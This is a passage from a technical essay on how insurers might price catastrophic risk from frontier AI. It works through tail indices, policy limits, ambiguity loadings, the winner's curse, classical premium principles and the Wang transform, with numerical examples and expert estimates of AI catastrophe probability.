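| 1.9 times the old pace | 4.3% | $10.2 million |

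METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, which would put next year's chance between 3.1% and 6.5%. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Underwriters can't check all the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

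More capable models don't necessarily cause more claims. If the decline in incidents per unit of use is real, last year's data could lead an insurer to overcharge for routine errors and undercharge for a catastrophe that only the newest models could cause. Insurers could respond by writing policies that cover shorter periods, or by including terms that let them change the price when a developer deploys a much stronger model.

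### How the tail index and the limit interact

Frequency is only half of the estimate. In Example B, every loss is at least m = $100 million. With a limit of L, the expected loss is:

Expected loss = 0.02 × m × [1 + ((L ÷ m)^(1−α) − 1) ÷ (1 − α)]

When α is exactly 1, the expression in square brackets becomes 1 + ln(L ÷ m).

| Tail index | $1 billion limit | $10 billion limit | $100 billion limit | No limit |
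|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $4.7 million | $5.6 million | $5.9 million | $6 million |
| 1.2 | $5.7 million | $8.0 million | $9.5 million | $12 million |
| 1.0 | $6.6 million | $11.2 million | $15.8 million | Infinite |
| 0.8 | $7.8 million | $17.1 million | $31.8 million | Infinite |

Data on other kinds of disaster give little reassurance about which row to use. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail indices from earlier research: 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear power accidents and cyber losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. For operational losses at banks, such as fraud and system failures, six of eight business lines had an index below 1, but only two were significantly below it.

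An insurer would need many losses to estimate the index for AI. With k losses from a Pareto distribution, the standard error of the estimated index α is roughly α ÷ √k. If ten losses give an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 2.4, which includes both versions of Example B. If the estimate stayed at 1.5, ruling out an index of 1 would take about 35 losses, or 1,750 policy-years at one loss every 50 policy-years.

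Real losses have a maximum because the world has a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that models with an infinite expected loss often fit the data better, and that imposing a maximum can give varying or misleading results. In Example B with an index of 0.8, raising the cap on the loss from $1 trillion to $100 trillion raises the expected loss from $55 million to $150 million a year, and no claims data can show which cap is right.

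An underwriter who thinks 1.5 is probably right still can't ignore the lower values. Suppose the underwriter gives a 95% weight to an index of 1.5 and 5% to 0.8. Without a limit, the expected loss is:

0.95 × $6 million + 0.05 × ∞ = ∞

Any positive weight on an index of 1 or less has the same effect. With a $1 billion limit, the 5% weight adds only about 3% to the expected loss, and with a $100 billion limit it adds 22%.

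### Charging for uncertainty about the probability

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose an underwriter thinks the annual probability of the catastrophe in Example A is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, and considers each tenfold band within that range equally likely. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Its median is about 0.32%, but its mean is much higher:

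Mean = (10% − 0.01%) ÷ ln(10% ÷ 0.01%) ≈ 1.45%

On a $1 billion policy, the median probability gives an expected loss of $3.2 million and the mean gives $14.5 million. The mean is the correct figure because the high probabilities produce most of the claims. Probabilities above 1% have only a third of the weight but contribute about 90% of the mean. Raising the top of the range from 10% to 20% would increase the mean from 1.45% to 2.6%, while lowering the bottom to 0.001% would reduce it only to 1.1%.

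The estimate also changes with experience. Twenty developer-years without a catastrophe would lower the mean from 1.45% to about 0.76%, while a catastrophe in the first year would raise it to 5%. An insurer that starts from this distribution may have to more than triple its price after one claim.

Using the mean doesn't include an ambiguity loading, an extra charge for not knowing the probability. One reason for this loading is that pooling policies doesn't remove that uncertainty. Consider 1,000 policies of $1 million, each with the same annual probability of a claim, and suppose claims are independent once that probability is known. Expected claims are $14.5 million. If the probability is known to be 1.45%, the standard deviation is $3.8 million. If it follows the log-uniform distribution, the standard deviation is $23 million, because an error in the estimate affects every policy. Wang's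 pricing method has its own adjustment for uncertain parameters.

Underwriters charge more for ambiguous risks. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, sent questionnaires to 896 underwriters at 190 US insurers and received 171 replies from 43 companies. They asked the underwriters to quote premiums, excluding expenses and profit, for earthquake damage to a factory, a leaking underground storage tank, and a risk with no context. Versions of the questionnaire differed in whether experts agreed on the probability and size of the loss.

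For a 0.5% chance of a $1 million earthquake loss, the underwriters charged 28% more on average when the probability was ambiguous, 19% more when the size was uncertain, and 77% more when both were. Across four versions of the earthquake risk, the increase when both were uncertain ranged from 43% to 77%. The questions were hypothetical and only 19% of the underwriters replied, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

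A loading of that size would be far too small for Example A if the underwriter started from the median. Adding 77% to the median of $3.2 million gives $5.6 million, well below the true expected loss of $14.5 million. The underwriter has to calculate the mean before adding the loading.

Another approach is to price the worst plausible model. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) formalizes this caution with a decision-maker who judges each choice by the least favorable probability in a set. Suppose an underwriter gives weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to annual loss probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The expected loss on Example A is $2.35 million using the weighted average and $10 million using the worst probability.

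The worst-case price doesn't depend on the weights given to the models, which is useful when nobody can justify those weights. But it depends heavily on which models the underwriter considers plausible. Adding a fourth model in which the chance of loss is 10% raises the worst-case price to $100 million. Giving that model a weight of only 1% raises the average price to $3.3 million. An insurer could charge a price between the two, for example 70% of the average plus 30% of the worst case.

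### Expert estimates of AI catastrophe

Someone has to judge the weights, and many expert judgments don't include a number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low. Annual probabilities of 1% and 0.01% could both be called low, but on Example A the first gives an expected loss of $10 million and the second gives $100,000.

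Asking more people doesn't always help. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Two large studies provide estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated long-term risks for months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers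 on the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

| Estimate | Stated probability | Equivalent constant annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| AI specialists, median | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% |
| AI researchers, median | 5% in 100 years | 0.05% |
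| AI researchers, mean | 14.4% in 100 years | 0.16% |

An insurer can't use these figures directly to set a premium for Example A. A $1 billion loss is tiny compared with the disasters in the questions, so it should be much more likely, and an insurer might not survive to pay for those disasters. The figures are better evidence of how much informed people disagree. The specialists' annual figure is about six times the superforecasters', even after months of debate. Among the researchers, a minority with high estimates raises the mean to almost three times the median, as in the log-uniform example.

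Assuming a constant annual risk may matter even more. If the specialists' 12% all fell within the next ten years, the annual probability would be about 1.3%, eight times the figure in the table. An underwriter selling a one-year policy needs to ask experts about the risk in that year.

### The winner's curse

When insurers disagree about a risk and compete for the same customer, the buyer usually chooses the lowest quote, which tends to come from the insurer that underestimated the risk the most. This is the winner's curse, and it can produce losses even if the insurers' estimates are right on average.

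Suppose the true expected loss is $10 million. Several insurers make independent estimates that are typically too high or too low by a factor of two (a lognormal error with a standard deviation of ln 2). Each charges 1.35 times its estimate, the multiple from the car insurance example.

| Insurers competing | Typical lowest estimate | Winning premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $13.5 million |
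| 3 | $5.6 million | $7.5 million |
| 5 | $4.5 million | $6.0 million |
| 10 | $3.4 million | $4.6 million |

When five insurers compete, the winner typically collects $6 million for a risk that costs $10 million a year. Car insurers mostly avoid this underpricing because their estimates are close together. If the typical error were 5%, the lowest of five estimates would be only about 6% too low.

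An insurer can correct for the winner's curse by estimating the loss as if it already knew that every competitor had quoted more. In this example, five insurers would each have to multiply their estimates by about 2.2 for the typical winning quote to cover the expected loss, before any other loading. The correction grows with the number of competitors and with how much the insurers' estimates differ. An insurer that makes the correction may lose business to one that doesn't, and with catastrophic risks, it could take decades to learn from the losses which of them was right.

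## Choosing a premium principle: the tests and the simple loadings

An underwriter who has a loss distribution still needs a rule, called a premium principle, for turning it into a price. Actuaries have many such principles, and for the same catastrophe some give a price hundreds of times higher than others. Actuaries usually narrow the choice by listing the properties any sensible price should have and checking which principles satisfy them.

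### Five tests

In this table, H(X) is the premium for a loss X, E[X] is the expected loss and S(x) is the survival function.

| Test | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least the expected loss | H(X) ≥ E[X] | An insurer that charges less loses money on average. |
| No more than the largest possible loss | H(X) ≤ max X | The buyer would do better to keep the money and pay for the worst case. |
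| No discount for a uniformly worse risk | If X has the lower S(x) at every x, H(X) ≤ H(Y) | Nobody should pay less for cover against likelier or larger losses. |
| No gain from splitting | H(X + Y) ≤ H(X) + H(Y) | Otherwise buyers could save money by insuring the parts separately. |
| Additivity across layers | H(whole) = sum of H(layers) | The total price shouldn't depend on where the contracts divide the loss. |

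The tests for splitting and layers are controversial. Tsanakas and Desli report the criticism that the splitting test ignores the danger of holding many contracts that depend on the same event. An insurer that already covers a developer has good reason to charge extra for covering that developer's customers, because one model failure could trigger claims on all the policies.

The case for layer additivity is that traders could otherwise profit without risk by buying cover in one form and selling it in another. Albrecht (1992) replies that it isn't reasonable to expect insurance markets to eliminate such profits the way financial markets do. Wang, in *Implementation of Proportional Hazards Transforms in Ratemaking*, accepts that a single insurer might want to charge more for a whole $100 million risk than the combined premium for ten separate $10 million layers, but argues that ten insurers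 could take one layer each and competition would make them pass the saving on to the buyer. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, where few insurers offer large limits.

### Six simple principles

| Principle | Premium | How it adds a loading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | (1 + θ) E[X] | A fixed percentage of the expected loss |
| Variance | E[X] + β Var[X] | A charge proportional to the variance |
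| Standard deviation | E[X] + λ √Var[X] | A charge proportional to the standard deviation |
| Exponential | (1 ÷ a) ln E[e^(aX)] | Large losses count exponentially more |
| Esscher | E[X e^(hX)] ÷ E[e^(hX)] | An average that gives large losses exponentially more weight |
| Proportional hazard | ∫ S(x)^(1/ρ) dx, with ρ above 1 | A higher chance of exceeding every amount |

The exponential principle comes from economics. Gerber starts with an insurer that values a gain of x at (1 − e^(−ax)) ÷ a, so each extra dollar of loss counts for more than the one before. The premium is the price at which selling the policy leaves this value unchanged on average.

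The proportional-hazard principle adjusts probabilities instead. It raises the chance of exceeding each loss amount to the power 1/ρ, so with ρ at 1.5, a 1% chance becomes 0.01^(1/1.5), or 4.6%. The premium is the area under the curve of adjusted probabilities.

| Principle | At least expected loss | At most largest loss | No discount for worse risk | No gain from splitting | Layers add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
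| Expected value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Standard deviation | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Exponential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Esscher | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proportional hazard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gerber gives an example in which the variance principle charges more than the buyer could lose. A loss is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and β is 0.3. The expected loss is 5 and the variance is 25, so the premium is 5 + 0.3 × 25 = 12.5. A certain loss of 10 is worse, but it has no variance, so its premium is only 10. The standard-deviation principle has the same defect for near-certain losses. With λ at 0.3, the premium for a 95% chance of losing $1 billion is $1.015 billion.

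The Esscher principle fails more subtly. Suppose a risk has a 50% chance of a $10 million loss and a 50% chance of no loss, and h is 1 per million dollars. The premium is just under $10 million. If the no-loss outcome becomes a $9 million loss, the premium drops to $9.7 million, because the new loss takes weight away from the $10 million loss.

The exponential principle can charge less for a risk that is split into smaller policies. If a is 2.4 per billion dollars, the 1% version of Example A costs $39.8 million as one policy but a total of $19.1 million as two policies of $500 million, even though both would pay out on the same event. This discount is sensible if two insurers each take half, but it is a loophole if one insurer sells both policies. The variance and Esscher principles have the same loophole. For independent risks, all three principles set a combined price equal to the sum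 of the separate prices.

Wang explains why proportional hazards passes every test, using a theorem that Schmeidler first proved. A rule must transform the survival function if it prices a certain dollar at a dollar, never charges less for a worse risk, and gives prices that add up across layers and any other losses that rise and fall together. Proportional hazards is one such rule, and the Wang transform, which shifts probabilities on the normal scale, is another.

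The expected-value principle fails only one test, and only for likely losses. If θ is 3, the premium exceeds the loss only when the loss has a probability above 25%. But the principle charges the same premium for a steady risk and a volatile one with the same expected loss. The pricing formula from Trout and colleagues is an expected-value principle, and in the deployer example it gave a multiple of 1.39. With the same multiple, an insurer would receive $139,000 for putting $1 billion at stake in the 0.01% version of Example A, which is a good reason to use the formula only for deployers.

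### Example A

To compare the principles on Example A, we can set θ = 3 and λ = 0.3, with β = 3, a = 2.4 and h = 1.42, each per billion dollars. Each parameter gives a premium of roughly $40 million for the 1% version. The proportional-hazard rule keeps ρ at 1.5 and gives a slightly higher premium.

| Principle | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year | Multiple at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $40.0 million | $4.0 million | $0.40 million | 4 |
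| Variance | $39.7 million | $4.0 million | $0.40 million | 4 |
| Standard deviation | $39.8 million | $10.5 million | $3.1 million | 31 |
| Exponential | $39.8 million | $4.2 million | $0.42 million | 4.2 |
| Esscher | $40.1 million | $4.1 million | $0.41 million | 4.1 |
| Proportional hazard | $46.4 million | $10.0 million | $2.2 million | 22 |

For a rare all-or-nothing loss, four of the principles give almost the same answer. The variance is nearly proportional to the probability p, so the variance principle behaves like a fixed percentage loading, and so do the exponential and Esscher principles. The standard deviation is roughly $1 billion × √p, which falls much more slowly than p, and the proportional-hazard premium is exactly $1 billion × p^(1/ρ). Under the standard deviation and proportional-hazard principles, the premium therefore becomes a larger multiple of the expected loss as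 the catastrophe becomes rarer.

A multiple that rises as the probability of loss falls seems right for frontier AI, since estimates of very small probabilities are the least reliable, but the standard-deviation rule may raise it too much. In a computer repair example, Wang set the standard-deviation and proportional-hazards rules to give the same premium at a 1% probability, with a loading suited to an ambiguous risk. At 0.1%, the multiple was 3.60 under the standard-deviation rule and 2.45 under proportional hazards.

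Under all six rules, ambiguity doesn't change the premium in Example A unless the underwriter changes the rule's parameter. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 1.9%, the chance of paying $1 billion is 1%, just as it would be if everyone agreed on 1%. The distribution is the same, so the premium is too. Wang suggests, as an illustration, an exponent 1/ρ of 0.96 to 1 for slightly ambiguous risks and 0.5 to 0.8 for extremely ambiguous ones. On the 1% version, an exponent of 0.96 gives a premium of $12 million, while the extremely ambiguous range gives $25 million to $100 million, so the premium depends heavily on which exponent the underwriter chooses.

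### Example B without a limit

Example A has a maximum loss of $1 billion, but Example B has no maximum, so most of the principles fail to give it a finite price. Above $100 million, Example B's survival function falls as x^(−α), and each principle needs a different integral to converge for its price to be finite.

The expected loss, as before, is finite when α is above 1. For the variance, we also need the average squared loss:

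E[X²] = ∫ 2x S(x) dx

The integrand falls as x^(1−α), so the integral is finite only if α is above 2. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is finite under the same condition.

The exponential principle requires a finite value for:

E[e^(aX)] = 1 + ∫ a e^(ax) S(x) dx

However small a is, e^(ax) eventually grows faster than any power of x falls, so the integral is infinite for every tail index. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses this property to define a heavy tail, a definition that also includes the lognormal distribution actuaries use for motor claims. In *Premium Calculation for Fat-Tailed Risk*, Gay developed a "power principle" to replace the exponential principle in such cases. In the Esscher formula, the numerator and denominator are both infinite. If we cap the loss and then raise the cap, the premium rises without limit.

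For the proportional-hazard principle, S(x)^(1/ρ) falls as x^(−α/ρ), so the premium is finite only when α is above ρ. *Statistical estimate of the proportional hazard premium of loss under random censoring* (2016) gives the same condition for reinsurance with no upper limit. For Example B, the premium is then:

H = 0.02^(1/ρ) × $100 million × α ÷ (α − ρ)

| Principle | Finite without a limit when | Example B, tail index 1.5 | Example B, tail index 0.8 |
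|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, θ = 3 | α > 1 | $24 million | Infinite |
| Variance | α > 2 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Standard deviation | α > 2 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Exponential | Never | Infinite | Infinite |
| Esscher | Never | Infinite | Infinite |
| Proportional hazard, ρ = 1.5 | α > ρ | Infinite | Infinite |

Even the rule that passed every test gives an infinite premium for a risk with a tail index of 1.5 and an expected loss of $6 million. Lowering ρ to 1.2 brings the premium down to $19 million, but with the same ρ it would be $50 million if the index were 1.3 and $96 million if it were 1.25. Ten observed losses are too few to distinguish these values. *Pricing risk when distributions are fat tailed* (2016) gives a similar warning about indices near 1, where premiums are highly sensitive to the index, which insurers know only roughly, if at all.

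### How the limit drives the price

Once the policy has a limit, all six principles give a finite premium. This table shows Example B with a tail index of 1.5 and the parameters from Example A.

| | $1 billion limit | $10 billion limit | $100 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $4.7 million | $5.6 million | $5.9 million |
| Expected value | $18.9 million | $22.4 million | $23.5 million |
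| Variance | $10.5 million | $27.7 million | $79.9 million |
| Standard deviation | $17.8 million | $31.4 million | $53.0 million |
| Exponential | $9.1 million | $5.5 billion | $94 billion |
| Esscher | $9.3 million | $9.6 billion | Almost $100 billion |
| Proportional hazard | $24.3 million | $41.3 million | $58.3 million |

Raising the limit from $1 billion to $100 billion adds only about a quarter to the expected loss, but it multiplies the proportional-hazard premium by 2.4, the standard-deviation premium by 3 and the variance premium by almost 8. The increases are larger with a heavier tail. With a tail index of 0.8, the proportional-hazard premium rises from $38 million to $388 million.

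The exponential figures look absurd, but there is some sense in them. For a large limit L, the premium is roughly:

H ≈ L − ln(1 ÷ S(L)) ÷ a

The premium depends on the chance of a full-limit loss only through its logarithm, so making that loss ten times less likely would cut the price of the $10 billion policy by less than $1 billion. The parameter a depends on the insurer's size. Buhlmann derives the exponential principle from a maximum acceptable chance of ruin, and a value of 2.4 per billion dollars suits an insurer with $1.9 billion of capital that will accept a 1% chance. A premium of $5.5 billion amounts to a refusal, because an insurer that small shouldn't sell a $10 billion policy.

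Insurers can charge much less if they share the risk. Gerber showed that insurers using the exponential principle minimize their total premium by dividing each loss in proportion to their risk tolerance. Ten insurers of this size, each paying a tenth of every loss, would together charge $7.2 million for the same $10 billion of cover.

Under the standard-deviation rule, splitting a policy into layers can instead raise its total price. A $10 billion policy costs $31 million whole, but about $37 million when split into one layer up to $1 billion and another above it. The proportional-hazard price is $41 million either way. The effect of layering was a practical concern for ISO, which publishes rates for different policy limits. According to Wang, ISO based its risk loadings on the variance until the mid-1980s and then on the standard deviation until the early 1990s.

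An underwriter can test how much a price depends on the limit by doubling the limit and recalculating. In Example B, with an index of 1.5, raising the limit from $10 billion to $20 billion adds 2% to the expected loss. The premium rises by 12% under proportional hazards, 17% under the standard-deviation rule, 36% under the variance rule and more than 170% under the exponential rule.

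## Pricing with the Wang transform

The proportional-hazard principle raises small probabilities so steeply that it can give an infinite premium for a loss with a modest average. The Wang transform, a later rule, raises them by much less. Wang (1999) proposed it in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* for both insurance losses and financial assets.

### Shifting probabilities on the normal scale

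For a loss with survival function S(x), the transform is:

S*(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) + λ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It converts a position on the curve into the probability of landing below that position, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a position. The parameter λ shifts every probability the same distance along the curve. The premium is the area under the new survival function:

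H = ∫ S*(x) dx

In the 1% version of Example A, the probability of 1% corresponds to a position of −2.326. Adding an illustrative λ of 0.45 gives −1.876. The probability of landing below −1.876 is 3.03%, so the premium is 3.03% of $1 billion, or $30.3 million.

| Annual probability | Adjusted probability | Premium | Multiple | Multiple under proportional hazard, ρ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.03% | $30.3 million | 3.0 | 4.6 |
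| 0.1% | 0.41% | $4.1 million | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.054% | $0.54 million | 5.4 | 22 |

The multiple still rises as the catastrophe becomes rarer, but slowly. At a probability of one in a million, it would be 8.4, compared with 100 under proportional hazard.

In Example B, the transform applies to the whole survival function. With a tail index of 1.5, the annual chance of a loss above $100 million rises from 2% to 5.4%, and the chance of a loss above $10 billion rises from 0.002% to 0.013%. The premium for a $1 billion limit is $14.7 million, about three times the expected loss. The Wang transform passes the same five tests as proportional hazard, so the prices of a policy's layers sum to the price of the whole policy, and doubling the size of a policy doubles its price.

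### The sign of λ

Many papers write the transform with F(x) = 1 − S(x), the probability that an outcome is at most x. For an asset, Wang (2002), in *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, uses:

F*(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(x)) + λ)

This makes low values more likely, so it lowers the price of an asset. Applying it to a loss with the same positive λ would make small losses more likely and reduce the premium. An underwriter can add λ to the position of S(x) or subtract it from the position of F(x) and get the same answer.

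Published papers use different sign conventions for λ. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) keeps the asset formula and makes λ negative for losses. Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, subtract a positive λ. Copying a value of λ from one paper into another's formula can easily reverse the adjustment. In the 1% version of Example A, the wrong sign gives a premium of $2.7 million, about a quarter of the expected loss. A premium below the expected loss is a reliable indication of this mistake.

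### λ as the market price of risk

The market price of risk, λ, is the extra return investors demand for each unit of risk. For an investment with normally distributed returns, λ equals the Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. For a normally distributed loss, the Wang premium is the expected loss plus λ standard deviations, the same formula as the standard-deviation principle.

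This equivalence does not hold for catastrophes. In the 1% version of Example A, a λ of 0.45 produces a loading of $20.3 million, which is only 0.2 standard deviations. An underwriter who needs a Sharpe ratio of 0.45 on this policy would undercharge by using 0.45 as λ.

The capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of investment returns, holds that investors earn extra returns only for risks that they can't diversify away. Wang extends this idea to insurance:

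λᵢ = ρᵢ × λ_M

Here λ_M is the price of risk for the market as a whole, and ρᵢ is the correlation between the market and the insurer's position on risk i. The insurer loses money when it pays a claim, so ρᵢ is positive if claims tend to come when markets fall. If λ_M is 0.5, a correlation of 0.9 gives a λ of 0.45 and a premium of $30 million for the 1% version of Example A, while a correlation of 0.2 gives a λ of 0.1 and a premium of $13 million. If AI catastrophes had no connection with other losses, λ would be zero and the premium would equal the expected loss.

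Wang calculates the correlation in this formula after converting both variables to positions on the normal curve. The ordinary correlation can be close to zero even when one variable completely determines the other, if one of them is skewed enough, and insurance losses are often very skewed.

λ also depends on how long the risk lasts. If estimates of the loss drift randomly over time, Wang's model makes λ grow with the square root of the time to settlement. An annual λ of 0.45 becomes 0.9 for claims that take four years to settle, and the premium for the 1% version of Example A rises from $30 million to $77 million before any discount for interest. Long court cases over a developer's liability could therefore raise the premium considerably without changing the expected payment.

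### Deriving the transform from a market for risk

The transform would have a firmer basis if it followed from the behavior of insurers and investors. Wang (2003), in *Equilibrium Pricing Transforms*, derives it from a model that Buhlmann published in 1980. In the model, many participants face possible losses and trade risk with each other until nobody wants to trade further. Each participant has an exponential utility function, as in the exponential premium principle. The resulting price of a loss X is:

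Price = E[X e^(λ₀Z)] ÷ E[e^(λ₀Z)]

Z is the total loss of everyone in the market, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ₀ is the market price per unit of that total risk. The formula gives extra weight to outcomes in which everyone loses money at once.

Wang adds two assumptions. The total loss is normally distributed, and X moves with a normal variable V that has a correlation of ρ with Z. The total loss then consists of ρV and an independent remainder. The remainder cancels out of the formula, leaving:

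Price = E[X e^(λV)] ÷ E[e^(λV)], where λ = ρλ₀

Weighting a standard normal variable V by e^(λV) moves its mean from 0 to λ, which is the shift in the Wang transform. The same model produces the Esscher principle if it instead assumes a small number of participants and a risk independent of all the others.

In the model, premiums can rise even when the probability of a loss hasn't changed. Paying for a disaster uses up capital, which makes the remaining participants more averse to risk and raises λ₀. Wang notes that earthquake cover became much more expensive after the attacks of September 11, 2001, although the attacks didn't make an earthquake in California more likely. An AI catastrophe could similarly raise the price of next year's AI cover even if insurers learned nothing from it about the probability of another.

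Assuming that the total loss is normally distributed is reasonable when there are many largely unrelated risks and each is small compared with the market. A $1 billion policy could be small enough. But a catastrophe that affected most businesses would account for much of the total loss, so the total would no longer be normally distributed and the derivation would fail for the largest risks.

### Adding a factor for parameter uncertainty

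Catastrophe bonds provide a test of the transform because their investors bear a rare loss whose estimated probability is published. The bonds' spread, or return above the risk-free rate, serves as the premium. *Ambiguity Aversion, Generalized Esscher Transform, And Catastrophe Risk Pricing* (Zhu, 2007) starts from the observation that the ratio of spread to expected loss is highest for the bonds least likely to lose money. A single λ produces this pattern only weakly, because the ratio it implies rises slowly as losses become less likely.

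In an empirical study of catastrophe and corporate bonds, Wang found that λ alone couldn't explain the spreads. A version with a second factor fitted them very well:

S*(x) = Q(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) + λ)

Q is the cumulative distribution function of a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. The fewer its degrees of freedom, k, the heavier its tails. Statisticians use this distribution when they estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal population from a small sample. Wang uses it to represent uncertainty about the estimated loss distribution.

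| Annual probability | Premium with λ = 0.45 only | Premium with λ = 0.45 and k = 5 | Multiple with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30.3 million | $59.7 million | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | $4.1 million | $23.0 million | 23 |
| 0.01% | $0.54 million | $11.1 million | 111 |

When the catastrophe becomes 100 times less likely, the premium falls by a factor of 56 with λ alone but only 5.4 with the second factor. For a one-in-a-million event, the two-factor premium is still $3.8 million, compared with an expected loss of $1,000. An underwriter using the two-factor version has little need to know whether the probability is 0.1% or 0.01%, but does need to choose k. At a probability of 0.1%, the premium is $39 million with k at 3 and $12 million with k at 10. In sampling theory, k reflects the number of observations, so an underwriter with no observed AI catastrophes has no obvious value to use.

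The second factor also makes the transform fail one of the five tests. If a $1 billion loss has a 99.9% chance of occurring, the two-factor premium is about $992 million, less than the expected loss of $999 million. This matters little for catastrophe cover, but it makes the two-factor version unsuitable for pricing all of an insurer's policies.

### What the second factor pays for

The second factor may fit bond prices well without measuring parameter uncertainty. *The Pricing of Event Risks with Parameter Uncertainty* (Froot and Posner, 2002) models rational investors who are unsure of the probability of a disaster. In its numerical examples, the uncertainty adds only 1 to 2 basis points to the spread, or $100,000 to $200,000 a year on $1 billion of cover. In many cases it reduces the spread. By comparison, the Student-t adds $29 million in the 1% version of Example A.

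This fits Example A, where ambiguity alone doesn't change the chance of a payment. Something else must explain most of the spread. Investors may dislike ambiguity for its own sake, as Zhu proposes, or they may think the published probabilities are too low.

In *An Extension of the Wang Transform Derived from Bühlmann's Economic Premium Principle*, Kijima and Muromachi (2006) accept that Wang's two-factor version fits market data better, but show that it doesn't follow from Bühlmann's model and argue that it lacks a sound economic interpretation. They then derive a family of transforms that do follow from the model, including one based on the Student-t distribution, which produces thinner tails than the original transform. With λ at 0.45 and 5 degrees of freedom, the Student-t transform's multiple levels off at about 2.7 as losses become rarer, while the multiple in Wang's version passes 100.

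An underwriter therefore has to decide what the second factor is for, or risk charging twice for the same uncertainty. In the earlier case, for instance, the probability in Example A could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, with a median of 0.32% and a mean of 1.45%.

| Probability used | Adjustment | Premium on Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.32% | λ and Student-t | $36 million |
| Mean, 1.45% | λ only | $41 million |
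| Mean, 1.45% | λ and Student-t | $72 million |

Using the mean already allows for the chance that the probability is much higher than the median. Applying the Student-t to the median happens to have a similar effect on the price here, but the result depends on k. An underwriter who uses the mean and then adds the Student-t needs a separate reason for the extra $31 million, such as a deliberate loading for ambiguity.

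### Heavy tails

With λ alone, the transform leaves the tail index unchanged. Let z be the distance of S(x) below the middle of the normal curve, so z = −Φ⁻¹(S(x)). Far out in the tail:

S*(x) ≈ S(x) × e^(λz − λ²/2), with z ≈ √(2α ln x)

The multiplier grows with x, but more slowly than any power of x. S*(x) therefore falls at essentially the same rate as S(x), and the premium for an unlimited policy is finite whenever the tail index is above 1. Under proportional hazard, the premium is finite only when the index is above ρ, a stricter condition.

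The Student-t changes this completely. Its own tail falls as a power of z, so for large losses:

S*(x) ≈ c ÷ (2α ln x)^(k/2)

The constant c depends on k. Because ln x grows slowly, the adjusted probability falls more slowly than 1/x for every value of α and k, and the area under it is infinite. The area is also infinite for a lognormal loss, even though the loss has a finite mean and variance, because z rises in proportion to ln x and S*(x) therefore falls only as a power of ln x. The two-factor premium can be finite for unlimited losses with light tails. For example, it is finite for exponentially distributed losses if k is above 2.

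| Example B | $1 billion limit | $10 billion limit | $100 billion limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, index 1.5 | $4.7 million | $5.6 million | $5.9 million | $6 million |
| λ only, index 1.5 | $14.7 million | $19.1 million | $21.1 million | $22.6 million |
| λ and Student-t, index 1.5 | $37 million | $130 million | $530 million | Infinite |
| Expected loss, index 0.8 | $7.8 million | $17.1 million | $31.8 million | Infinite |
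| λ only, index 0.8 | $24.0 million | $61.6 million | $136 million | Infinite |
| λ and Student-t, index 0.8 | $51 million | $260 million | $1.4 billion | Infinite |

With an index of 1.5, raising the limit from $1 billion to $100 billion increases the λ-only premium by 44% but multiplies the two-factor premium by 14. Most of the two-factor premium for the $100 billion policy pays for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, whose expected cost is less than $300,000 a year. The two-factor version is therefore usable only with a limit, and that limit largely determines the price.

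### Pelsser's objection

Wang presented the transform as a universal framework, partly because it reproduces the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method for pricing options on shares. Financial theory requires prices that leave no arbitrage, meaning no opportunity to profit without risk or investment. If traders can reproduce a contract's payment by buying and selling other assets, the contract must cost the same as that trading strategy. Pelsser (2008), in *On the Applicability of the Wang Transform for Pricing Financial Risks*, proves that the transform matches this price only under restrictive conditions, so its agreement with Black-Scholes is a special case. One condition is that the ratio of an asset's expected drift to its volatility does not depend on the asset's price, although it may change over time.

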